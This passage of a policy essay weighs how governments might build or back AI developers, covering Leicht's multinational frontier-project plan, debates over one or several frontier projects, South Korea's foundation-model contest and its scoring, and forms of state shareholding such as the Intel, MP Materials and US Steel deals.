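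The market has become more crowded since RAND's study. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, published in June 2026, the number of companies developing language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent over the same period. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and few of their models stayed there for more than a few months. But a developer can be among the eight with a cheap model of middling quality. Goldstein and Salib name only three companies at the very top, and perhaps xAI as a fourth.

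The OECD still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, and the industries that supply it are more concentrated. In 2023 Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for the chips that most AI developers use, and three companies had 74 per cent of cloud computing. The OECD also found market shares hard to measure. ChatGPT's lead among consumer chatbots shows that one firm can have most of the customers even when its rivals have comparable technology.

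Rising costs could still reduce the number of developers. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* reports that the computing power behind frontier models grew about fourfold a year for 15 years. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) explains that a market of a given size can support fewer developers as fixed costs rise, although the market is growing too. If training costs quadrupled each year and the money available to cover them only tripled, a market that could support eight developers would support six after a year and four or five after two. Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best model uses it to build the next one sooner. Leicht already sees signs of a shake-out, since xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic.

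The evidence so far favours Goldstein and Salib, but most governments are limited by their own budgets rather than by the world market. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computers for it $20.6 billion. A country with $30 billion could pay for one such attempt, but if it split the money evenly between two developers, neither could afford the computers. So a government may have to choose one developer even if the world has room for eight. But a limited budget doesn't justify protecting that developer from rivals whose investors are willing to pay. A government might reasonably block rivals in a true natural monopoly, where a second network would be wasteful.

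### Leicht's plan for a frontier project

*The Moonshot* tries to work out what it would take for countries other than the United States and China to build a frontier model. Leicht assumes that frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no US ally can rely on the United States for access to it. A country that accepts both assumptions has to own a frontier developer, whatever it costs.

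No middle-sized country could pay for an AI champion alone or resist American pressure to stop. Leicht therefore proposes a coalition founded by the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation to join, but they depend too much on American security guarantees to be reliable founders. Members would hand over most of their contributions of money, staff and computing access at the start, on terms that stop them from taking these back if Washington offers a better deal. Other countries could buy guaranteed access without full voting rights.

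The vehicle would look like a private company, because every successful frontier developer does. Its leaders would need a record of excellent research and of building large organisations. It would have offices in several cities and buy roughly half of the coalition's existing AI sector, taking over useful teams from companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Leicht would not build the project around any of these companies, because none has come close to the frontier and top researchers would be reluctant to join what they see as a failed competitor.

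Each government would appoint a "czar", a senior figure of roughly ministerial rank with an expert staff. The czars would explain the project's needs to ministers and explain ministers' limits to the project team, but would not take part in the technical work. Because they would already believe in the project, they would be useful advocates but would not oversee it well, so someone else would have to do that.

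Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, made up as follows.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips and the data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Payments to keep public support, such as help with energy bills | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing and existing public supercomputers, until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
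| Electricity, power stations and grid connections | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht presents these numbers as rough estimates, and some of them don't quite add up. The budget allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year each, they would cost $3–5 billion over four years. The $3 billion for electricity looks low, because running data centres at 5.5 gigawatts all year would cost nearly $4 billion at $80 per megawatt-hour. These errors are small compared with the cost of the chips. The whole plan would cost roughly half a per cent of the founding members' combined GDP each year. It would cost several hundred times as much as Britain's Sovereign AI Fund.

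Governments would provide most of the money and own the resulting company, though they could sell some of their shares later. Leicht expects a first model within months of the first data centres opening. It would be a few months behind the frontier, and a frontier model would follow perhaps two years after the launch. At first the main customers would be governments and companies with high security needs. The coalition might then have to push other businesses towards the project's models even where American ones were available, which would give the champion a captive market and weaken its reasons to innovate.

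The chips are the weakest point, because nearly all of them come from American companies. If the US government blocked the sale, the coalition would threaten to withhold supplies that American chipmaking depends on, such as the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. Leicht hopes that Nvidia, which would lose a customer and its own supplies, would then lobby for the project. The coalition might have to carry out its threat, which would hurt its own companies too.

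Leicht doesn't expect any government to try, and writes near the end of the essay, "In the real world, none of this will happen." Leicht suggests that some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that the idea is absurd. For now, Leicht would rather countries negotiate access, attract American investment and get better at using foreign models, but admits that this leaves them dependent on decisions made in Washington.

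### Does the frontier require a single vehicle?

Even if Leicht's two assumptions are correct, they show only that a coalition needs at least one frontier developer, not that it should have exactly one.

The argument for backing one champion is that chips, power and experienced researchers are scarce, and a frontier training run needs a lot of them in one place. Suppose one well-funded laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of reaching the frontier. If three laboratories shared the same money and each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27 per cent, so splitting the money would be slightly worse. If each had a 15 per cent chance, the figure would rise to 39 per cent and splitting would be clearly better. But if a third of the money were too little for any serious attempt, all three would fail. The choice depends on how quickly a laboratory's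 chances fall as its budget shrinks.

Some of Leicht's own examples suggest that money isn't the main obstacle. Meta has spent enormous sums on AI and is still struggling, which Leicht attributes partly to internal conflict. A coalition that appointed the wrong leaders to its only laboratory would have the same problem, with no other laboratory to fall back on.

As a compromise, the coalition could own one set of data centres and let two teams compete for time on them. Chips, data centres, temporary computing and power make up about two-thirds of the budget, and two laboratories could share them. Staff account for only about 13 per cent. Each team could run its own experiments and bid for the largest training runs. If both needed the whole system at once, one would have to wait, possibly for months. That delay would be a real disadvantage in a race, but it may be worth accepting to give a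 $500 billion project a second chance of success.

### Starting smaller, and what happened to Gaia-X

In *Airbus for AI*, Tan and colleagues also call for several countries to work together, but they would start by having each country nominate at least one existing company, public laboratory or partnership. The nominees would share the most expensive part of training and sell their models through one service. Each would adapt the models to its own country's language and laws and run them in local data centres, much as national airlines fly aircraft from a common manufacturer.

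Tan and colleagues would begin with two to four laboratories and existing open models. They estimate that ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing. Leicht thinks half measures like this are fatal, because a project that never reaches the frontier doesn't solve the problem of American control. A small start would show whether laboratories from different countries can work together and whether anyone wants what they make, but not whether they could build a frontier model. It probably wouldn't persuade a leading researcher to leave OpenAI, either. It makes sense as a cheap test of the partners, provided that nobody treats a working chatbot as evidence that the larger project will succeed.

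The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, falls between the two. It proposes a partnership with a few main research sites, shared costs and managers who can act without asking every member. The group notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies years ago and may not want to return, so it is less encouraging than it sounds.

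Unlike Leicht, Abecassis and colleagues believe clever methods can make up for a smaller budget. The five large computing centres that the European Union was planning at the time would together have had at least half a million chips, about a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral as examples of what a smaller budget can do. But they acknowledge that both companies were behind the frontier, and they argue elsewhere in the blueprint that being a fast follower isn't enough. These examples make a better case for a cheap follower than for a cheap frontier project.

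They do have a good answer to Leicht's all-or-nothing view. A partnership that failed to reach the frontier would still leave its members with trained engineers, useful data and computing centres. But a government could buy most of these benefits separately for much less, so they can't justify the whole cost.

Any multinational project also has to avoid the problems of Gaia-X, which Tan and colleagues cite as politically driven and commercially inefficient. Germany and France launched it in 2020 with 22 founding companies and organisations to reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud computing. Within about a year it had hundreds of members, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose dominance had worried its founders. Scaleway, a French cloud company and founding member, left in late 2021. Gaia-X produced technical standards and labels, but no European cloud service that could take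 many customers from American providers.

Gaia-X shows the risk of a consortium that has many members with conflicting interests and no product it must deliver. It doesn't prove that a joint AI developer would fail, because it never set out to become a single cloud company. Tan and colleagues' insistence on a few partners and one product is a sensible response to the risk. Leicht's plan also addresses it by giving one management team full control over the technical work.

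### Backing several domestic firms

A government that doesn't need a frontier model, or can't afford one, can support several smaller developers. Many useful products, such as a model that reads medical scans or checks contracts, cost far less than a general-purpose frontier model. Several companies can try at once, so ministers don't have to guess which will succeed. In the Chinese data on manufacturers, productivity was slightly higher where more firms shared the support, and that evidence applies better to these smaller projects than to frontier training.

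Having several suppliers also makes a country less fragile, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*. If every bank and ministry uses the same model, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. With three suppliers, a flaw in one would probably leave the other two working, unless all three had built their products on the same foreign model.

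The usual failure is spreading support too thinly, which Clifford warned about. Tan and colleagues describe how public laboratories across middle-sized countries have each trained a language model that few people use. A government can guard against this by supporting only as many firms as it can fund properly. It can also start with several and drop the weaker ones, as South Korea has done through a contest.

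### One project or several: racing, theft and power

The number of frontier projects affects how safely people develop AI, as well as cost and innovation. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a December 2024 paper from the research organisation Forethought, examined whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

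Developers who fear losing a race have a reason to shorten their safety tests. A merger would remove that pressure between Western laboratories, but the merged laboratory would still be racing China. Forethought is unsure whether the United States would then move faster, because it had pooled its chips, or more slowly, because a large merger is disruptive. China might also speed up in response. Competition can also improve safety if customers prefer the developer with the better record. Governments could reduce racing without a merger by requiring every laboratory to pass the same tests before releasing a model.

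Theft is another danger, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. If three laboratories hold equally dangerous models and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 27 per cent. A single project with the same protection would face a 10 per cent chance, but it would be a more valuable target and foreign spies could concentrate on it. On these figures it would still be safer unless the extra attention raised its risk above 27 per cent. A government could give three laboratories the same guards and security checks as one, but it would have more staff to vet, and thieves would need only one weak laboratory. Forethought considers the overall effect on security unclear.

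Forethought leans against a merger mainly because it could concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor, would probably work closely with the American government, and could leave other countries with less access to advanced AI. Whoever controlled it might be able to ignore courts, voters and allies. Forethought calls its conclusion a tentative guess and recommends work to make either arrangement safer. Even *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, accepts that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

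These arguments apply differently to a middle-sized country. Forethought was considering a merger of existing projects, most of them American. A British or European champion would usually be an additional project, so it could make the worldwide race slightly worse and give thieves another target, while making the United States and China less dominant. Leicht's recruitment plan makes the security problem worse because it relies on hiring people who know American laboratories' secrets, which Leicht compares to a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. Those people could just as easily leave the new project and take its secrets with them.

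A lone champion would still concentrate power inside the country. If it were the only domestic source of frontier AI and worked closely with the security services, a government could use it against its opponents, or the company could put pressure on the government. Control by several countries offers some protection. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. The same should be true of other abuses. But the more members have a veto, the slower the project becomes, which was also a problem for Gaia-X.

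### Matching the option to the need

A government can use different options for different needs, such as buying closed models for its tax office and running open ones for its army. If British ministers still want the frontier developer that Clifford's plan asked for, they would have to find far more money or work with other countries. The table sets out when each option makes sense and what might show that a government has chosen wrongly.

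| Option | Conditions that favour it | Signs of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Buy access to closed models | A sudden loss of service would do little harm, and several foreign suppliers compete for the contract | An essential service comes to depend on one supplier |
| Run open models at home | A model some months old is good enough, and data has to stay in the country | Developers stop publishing new weights, or licences rule out an important use |
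| Support several domestic firms | The products are cheap enough for the budget to cover several serious attempts | No firm can afford the computing power it needs |
| Back one national champion | The need calls for a developer under national control, and the budget covers one serious attempt but not two | The champion falls further behind with each release, or investors abandon its domestic rivals |
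| Join a multinational project | Only a frontier model will do, foreign access is unreliable, no member can pay alone, and members commit money they can't take back | Members argue about sites and contracts before there is a product, or one makes a separate deal with Washington |

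## Choosing the champion by contest or by appointment

A government that wants to back a developer has to decide which one deserves the money. It can appoint an existing company, merge several, found a new one, or run a contest and drop the weakest team after each round. South Korea has been running such a contest since June 2025 and has published enough of the scores to show how its rules worked.

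### Appointing, merging and founding

Appointment is the quickest method, because ministers can look at the models a company has already released and sign a contract within weeks. But they learn only what the company did without the new money, and the companies they pass over may suspect that the winner was chosen for its connections. Those companies do avoid a public defeat, since appointment doesn't rank them.

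A merger brings scarce researchers and chips under one management, but the government does not learn from it which team was best. It also removes the rivals whose progress would have shown that the champion was slow. In 1968 the British government backed the merger that created ICL, a computer maker meant to compete with IBM. ICL inherited two incompatible ranges of computers and had to develop a third to replace them. By 1981 it needed state loan guarantees, and the Japanese company Fujitsu bought most of it in 1990. The losers in a merger are mostly engineers inside the new company whose projects it cancels, and the best of them may leave.

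A new company has no old products to protect, which helped TSMC, and it can choose all of its staff. But it has no track record, so the government is betting on the founders. Existing laboratories may lose their best people to it without having had a chance to compete to be the champion.

In a contest, several teams build a model by the same deadline, and the government sees the results before it commits most of its money. But it has to wait for those results and pay for several models to get one or two. The teams also build whatever the judges reward. The losing teams get government support for a while, but their defeat is very public.

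### How South Korea set up its contest

South Korea's science ministry ran a contest called the independent AI foundation model project. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. The ministry wanted a Korean model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five consortia, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage.

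Most of the support was chips and data. The ministry planned to drop one team at each of three evaluations and support the last two until the end of 2027.

Each evaluation had 100 points. Benchmarks, which are standard tests with scored answers, counted for 40, a panel of experts for 35 and a panel of users for 25. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, described how this worked in the first round, in January 2026:

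- A public agency's own tests of mathematics, knowledge, safety and the handling of long texts were worth 10 of the benchmark points. Another 20 came from 13 well-known international tests, and 10 from tests that compared each model with a foreign one that its team was trying to match.
- Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs.
- Forty-nine people who work with AI, including heads of start-ups, tried websites built on the models and judged how useful and how cheap to run they were.

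LG came first in all three parts. Its total was 90.2, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*.

### Naver Cloud and the independence rule

The ministry eliminated NC AI because its scores were too low. Naver Cloud had enough points to stay, but the ministry eliminated it too because it decided that Naver's model was not independent.

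The project's rules required developers to do everything from the design to the main training themselves, instead of adapting a foreign model. The ministry took this to mean that a team could use open-source designs but had to start with fresh weights and train them itself. Naver had used open-source encoders, which turn video and sound into numbers the rest of the model can process, and had kept the weights their makers trained.

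The ministry said it had judged independence on technical, policy and ethical grounds. The policy aim was to prevent outsiders from controlling or restricting the model, and Naver had a fairly good case here because the encoders came without licence restrictions and nobody abroad can withdraw a file it has already downloaded. The technical argument favours the ministry, since a team that borrows an encoder has not shown that it can train one, and the project existed partly to build such skills. Checking a training log for weights trained from scratch is also easier than deciding whether a model is independent enough.

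Even so, disqualification was a heavy penalty for reusing a part. The ministry could have deducted points, or given Naver until the next round to train its own encoders. A better rule would count a model as domestic if its team could lose the foreign supplier and still run the model, change it, and replace any borrowed part within a fixed time, perhaps six months. That rule would still exclude a lightly adapted foreign model, because its developer could not rebuild it.

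Removing two teams left the ministry one short of the four it wanted, so it held an extra round. DigitalToday reported that any capable company could apply, including Naver, NC AI and the companies that had failed to make the original five. The winner would get chips, data and the title of "K-AI company". Naver accepted the ministry's decision and chose not to reapply. A well-known company may feel that free chips are not worth the risk of a second public defeat.

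In February, the place went to Motif Technologies, a small developer that had not been among the first five. Motif had less time to prepare than its rivals, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government: Upstage, SKT, and LG Advance in Second Dokpamo Evaluation* (2026), but it designed and trained a 314-billion-parameter model from scratch. Without the extra round, the ministry would not have learned that Motif could do this.

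### The August round

The ministry kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 points for the second round but changed how the points were awarded. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 now came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside measure that combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 15 came from the public agency's tests. Of the 25 points, the 49 professional users could award up to 15, and a new panel of 185 members of the public could award up to 10.

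On 18 August the ministry announced that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG would advance and Motif would not, although Motif had by far the highest score on the outside index. The ministry published the full results nine days later, after Motif asked for them and the other teams agreed. The points below come from Choi, Ahn and Seo (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개*, and the index scores from Han and Kim (2026), *Second Round of Dokpamo*.

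| Team | Outside index, out of 100 | Benchmarks, out of 40 | Experts, out of 35 | Users, out of 25 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry raised each remaining team's allocation from 768 Nvidia B200 chips to about 1,000, which cost roughly 40 billion won ($30 million) per team to rent. It planned to choose two finalists around the end of the year.

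Motif lost to LG by 3.2 points. Motif led by 16 points on the outside index, but the ministry divided index scores by four to fit them into 25 points, which cut the lead to about 4. Experts scored LG 2.4 points higher than Motif, and users scored it 4.8 points higher.

### Whether other weights would have saved Motif

The published scores are detailed enough to try other rules.

| Change to the scoring | Team eliminated | Points behind third place |
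|---|---|---|
| No change | Motif | 3.2 |
| Drop the public panel | Motif | 1.3 |
| Drop both user panels | LG AI Research | 1.4 |
| Raise benchmarks to 50 points and shrink the rest in proportion | Motif | 1.0 |
| Give 25 index points to the world's best model, and others in proportion | Motif | about 1 |
| Give 25 index points to the best Korean team, and others in proportion | LG AI Research | about 1 |

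Motif would have been eliminated under most reasonable weights. To overtake LG, it needed the users' scores to count for less than 10 points or the benchmarks for more than about 55, with the other parts keeping their proportions. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, said the public panel had not decided the result, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). The scores support this, but the two user panels together did decide it, since an average score from them would have put Motif just ahead of LG.

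How the ministry converted index scores into points mattered as much as the weights. No model in the world scored above 63 on the index in August, so more than a third of the scale did nothing to separate the teams. If the ministry had given the best Korean team full marks and scaled the others to match, LG would have been eliminated instead. Neither method is obviously right, but a team told only that the index is worth 25 points could easily miss how much the result depends on the formula. Han and Kim question whether the ministry had explained the formula well enough to the companies. The ministry says it agreed the method with the teams beforehand and that none objected to the final version.

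The teams' ranking also changed between rounds. In January LG came first and got full marks from the users. In August, with new tests and a different panel, it came third, though only 1.6 points separated the three remaining teams. A ministry would have appointed LG based on the January scores, SK Telecom based on the August scores, and Motif based on the outside index. Small differences between strong teams are weak evidence of which will be ahead a year later.

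### What the judges were measuring

Ahn, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, argued in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것* (2026) that dropping any of the teams would have caused an outcry, because the ministry had never properly defined what kind of project this was. That seems right. The ministry should probably have kept Motif if it wanted to find the most capable developer, but it had good reason to ask users if it wanted a model that Korean companies and public bodies would use soon.

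The ministry was less careful about how it asked users. They knew which company had made each model, so SK Telecom and LG, two of the best-known names in Korea, may have gained from their reputations. Nobody has shown how large that effect was. Motif asked for a blind test, and *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (Kim, 2026) reported that by early November the ministry was discussing one for the third round. Officials had objected that users can find out which model they are talking to by asking it questions. The ministry could avoid this by showing users recorded answers to the same set of questions, although users would then learn less about what a model is like to work with.

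The outside index has its own weakness, because a developer can train for the tests. AfterQuery, an American company that finds a model's weak points on benchmarks and supplies data to improve them, announced that it had been Motif's only data partner. Two of the tests it used to advertise Motif's results were part of the index. Motif's chief executive told Seo (2026), in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변*, that the data made the model better at many kinds of practical task and that the higher score followed from this. Ryu said the agency responsible for the assessment had found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Both statements can be true even if the model does somewhat better on the index than in everyday work.

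Several Korean academics suggested improvements to the contest's evaluation in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (Seo, 2026). Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use an outside index as a pass mark or give it 20 to 30 per cent of the points, because a larger share would mean spending Korean public money on climbing a foreign leaderboard. Lee would also replace users' impressions with reproducible measures, such as response times, running costs and results from trials in factories or public offices. These would suit a government that already knows what it wants the model for. Users can still notice faults that nobody thought to measure, so a small blind panel is worth keeping.

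### Did splitting the chips hold every team back?

By August the ministry was more worried about how far the Korean teams were behind the frontier than about how they ranked against each other. The leading American models scored between 61 and 63 on the index. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) reported that a Korean model would have needed more than 57 to meet the 95 per cent target. Motif reached about three-quarters of the top score, and the three teams that advanced reached between half and three-fifths of it.

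One explanation is that the contest spread scarce chips over too many teams. In October, Ryu said that companies and experts broadly agreed on this, and that Korea could keep up only by concentrating its resources (Ahn, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). With all the chips that the ministry now gives to three teams, one team could run larger experiments and finish them sooner.

But it would still have had only about 3,000 chips, and Leicht's plan for a frontier project needs about 3 million. According to the scaling measurements Goldstein and Salib cite, tripling computing power lowers a model's error by only about 5 per cent. Motif, which had the least time, also did better on the index than teams that had been in the contest from the start. The Korean teams were behind mostly because the total number of chips was small, and dividing them probably made a modest difference.

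The objection gets stronger as the budget grows, since a frontier training run needs a lot of chips in one place. This favours holding the contest early, when each entrant costs little to fund, and concentrating the money afterwards. South Korea had spent about 200 billion won on the project when it began to reconsider, according to Herald Economy's *2000억 투입하고 재검토하는 ‘독파모’* (2026), and it now plans to put 4.7 trillion won into a frontier model. The contest has cost about 4 per cent of that larger sum, so it would pay for itself if it cut the chance of wasting the whole sum by just over four percentage points.

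The more serious drawback of a contest is the time it takes. This one will have taken about 20 months by the time the ministry names two finalists, and the leading developers have replaced their best models several times since it began. A government that thinks it has only two or three years to catch up may reasonably prefer to appoint a champion and accept a higher risk of choosing badly.

### What the ministry has decided since August

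At first the ministry considered replacing the contest. When it announced the August results, one of its officials said a frontier model could be developed by a joint company owned by several firms or through a project led by one of them. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that two weeks later the government's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, asked for a review of whether the project could still narrow the gap. Ha also warned that the United States could restrict its best models again at any time.

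In October the ministry decided to continue the contest and start a separate frontier programme in March. The contest's third round runs until the end of January 2027, and the choice of two finalists is due in mid-February. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reported that the frontier programme would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data, and that companies would have to match the state's investment with private money. Ryu said it was unrealistic to aim to match the American leaders and hopes to come close to the best Chinese open models.

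The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, explained to parliament on 23 October why the ministry had separated the frontier programme from the contest. The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. But each team in the contest gets about 1,000 chips and the new programme will provide more than 10,000, so officials expected complaints that the state was favouring particular companies. They chose instead to hold an open call and to buy shares rather than give grants, according to Seo (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*. Bae had not yet decided whether to set up a new company.

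An open call is fairer to developers that never entered the contest or left it early, including Naver and Motif, but less fair to the three remaining teams, which have worked for a prize now worth much less than the frontier programme's. The finalists will have no automatic place in that programme, although the ministry plans to consider their results and may give them some priority. In *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모* (Lee, 2026), an expert who had judged the contest complained that the call would open in December, before anyone knew who the finalists were.

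The finalists' purpose is also in some doubt. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University said that companies and public bodies would probably choose a frontier model over the contest's winners if Korea built one (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Bae answers that many industries need a cheaper, faster or more specialised model. That is a good reason to fund such models, but a contest designed for them would use tests set by hospitals and shipyards instead of a general index.

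Parliament approved the 2027 budget on 2 December. It provides 4.6 trillion won for work on a top-level Korean model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (Kim, 2026). Ryu had promised to open the call as soon as the budget passed.

### Rules to settle before the first round

A government should write down what the contest is for and then fix the weights, the panels and the conversion formulas before any team starts work. This is difficult because AI changes so much during a two-year contest. *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"* (Seo, 2026) reports that the ministry plans a "moving target" for the third round and will set it together with the teams. The target has to move somewhat, since a test that every model passes is useless. But the ministry could fix in advance how it moves, for example by promising to compare each model with the best open model released at least three months before the deadline. Teams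 would then know what they were aiming at, and officials could not adjust the target after seeing who was winning.

The scoring should also allow for chance. If a second panel could easily have reversed the order of two teams, the government has little reason to eliminate one of them. It could announce in advance that it will eliminate a team only if that team scores more than, say, five points below the team above it. Under that rule, Motif would have stayed in the Korean contest for another round. Its chips would have cost 40 billion won, less than 1 per cent of the money for the frontier programme.

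An eliminated team needs a way back into the contest. The best argument for this is the extra round in January, which produced the model with the highest index score. Re-entry works better if the organisers tell the losing team exactly what to fix. When Motif formally objected in August, the ministry said it would look mainly at whether the evaluation had followed the correct procedure. That is normal for an appeal, but it gives a losing team little help in building a better model.

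Eliminated teams should keep their models, their data and the right to sell what they built. They could also keep a small share of the chips for six months, so that they don't have to dismiss researchers the country has just paid to train. Without such help, a defeat can do lasting harm, because customers may take it as proof of poor technology. An industry official told Nam that people had worried about this from the beginning. Other public programmes can reduce this harm. Kakao and KT both failed to get into the original five, but in August 2026 the government chose them and SK Telecom to run a free AI service for the public (Seo, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입*).

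The number of finalists should depend on what the next stage costs. A government can keep two while a serious attempt is cheap, but it may have to choose one when a single training run would take most of the available chips. It should tell the teams at the start when it will make that choice and what the winner will get. If it announces a much larger prize halfway through, as South Korea did, the best developers may give up on the current contest to prepare for whatever comes next.

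## Choosing the form and size of public ownership

Once a government has chosen a developer, it has to decide how much of the company to own, if any, and on what terms.

Suppose a champion is worth £1 billion. The table shows what each kind of stake would cost, what the state would receive if someone later bought the whole company at a low or high price, and how much control the state would usually have until then. Holders of preferred shares have the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and can often swap their shares for ordinary ones if the company does well. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed today, so its figures show the state's profit after paying for the shares.

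| Stake | Cost now (£m) | From a £300m sale (£m) | From a £3bn sale (£m) | Usual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | None as an owner |
| Ordinary shares, 10 per cent | 100 | 30 | 300 | A tenth of the votes, unless the contract limits them |
| Preferred shares that convert into 10 per cent | 100 | 100 | 300 | Few votes, but often a veto over a sale or new debts |
| Warrant for 10 per cent at today's price | 0 | 0 | 200 | None until the state buys the shares |
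| Golden share | 0 | 0 | 0 | Vetoes over named decisions |
| Ordinary shares, 60 per cent | 600 | 180 | 1,800 | Power to choose the board |
| All the shares | 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 | Complete |

Even without shares, a state receives part of a champion's profits through tax. At its main rate of corporation tax, Britain collects 25 per cent of a champion's taxable profits and the same share of its rivals', so officials have no financial reason to prefer one company. A fast-growing company can reinvest its income and pay little tax for years while its shares become very valuable, but a government that only wants money from AI should still explain why a tax would not raise it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested taxes on AI companies or on capital gains to pay for income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund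 tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

### A passive stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the American chipmaker Intel for 9.9 per cent of its shares. *When the State Joins the Cap Table* (Iqbal, 2026) describes the stake as explicitly passive. The government has no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to generally vote with Intel's board. It gains if the share price rises but leaves Intel's managers in charge.

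Intel's other shareholders paid for this arrangement. They gave up a tenth of the company for grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid, which they had expected Intel to receive free. The government also paid $20.47 a share on a day when the market price closed at $24.80. In return, it gave up its rights to claw back $2.2 billion of earlier grants and to share in profits from the projects those grants supported. It became a large shareholder but lost some control over how Intel used public money.

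One term does give the government influence without votes. The government has a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. If Intel sold the foundry when its shares stood at $80, the government could make $60 on each of about 240 million shares, or roughly $14 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. Intel can still sell the foundry, but the potential loss gives those shareholders a strong reason to oppose a sale.

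By the summer of 2026 Intel's share price had risen several times over, according to Patterson and Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Intel had also cut about 15 per cent of its workforce. The deal failed if the government wanted jobs, but may have succeeded if it wanted a stronger American alternative to TSMC. The government's gain is still only on paper, and a large sale of its shares could push the price down and hurt the company it set out to help.

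### Preferred shares and a price floor at MP Materials

MP Materials mines rare earths in California and makes magnets from them for motors and weapons. Its main problem was that Chinese producers could sell more cheaply, which made private investors reluctant to pay for new American factories. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought $400 million of the company's preferred shares and received a warrant to buy more stock. Iqbal reports that the Pentagon also lent the company $150 million, promised to support purchases of its new magnets and guaranteed a minimum price for ten years. Together, the preferred shares and the warrant could give the Pentagon about 15 per cent of the company.

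The guaranteed price is $110 a kilogram for MP's main product. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. The guarantee probably does more for MP than the share purchase, and the shares let taxpayers recover some of the cost if the company becomes valuable. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks such deals at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Patterson and Mallaby that without shares the taxpayer carries most of the risk of failure and gets none of the reward for success. The US government made a good profit on warrants from the 1980 rescue of the carmaker Chrysler.

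Managers keep control under such a deal, but they have less reason to cut costs. Another American mine without a guarantee has to sell at $60, so lenders will prefer MP. A long price guarantee would also be a poor fit for AI. If language model prices kept falling as fast as they did from 2024 to 2026, a floor set at today's price would be almost five times the market price in a little over two years.

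### A golden share in US Steel

To get the US government's approval to buy US Steel, the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed in June 2025 to give the government a golden share. The government paid nothing for it and receives no dividends. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, notes that the share lets the White House veto certain decisions, including closing production facilities, moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh and cutting the investment that Nippon promised.

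The government soon used this power. In September 2025 US Steel told workers in Granite City, Illinois, that it would stop processing steel slabs there. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned the company that the president would block the decision, and US Steel reversed it. R Street cites this as an example of political pressure to keep an unprofitable plant open. The company later decided to restart one of the plant's blast furnaces because demand had improved, so the intervention may have cost less than it seemed to.

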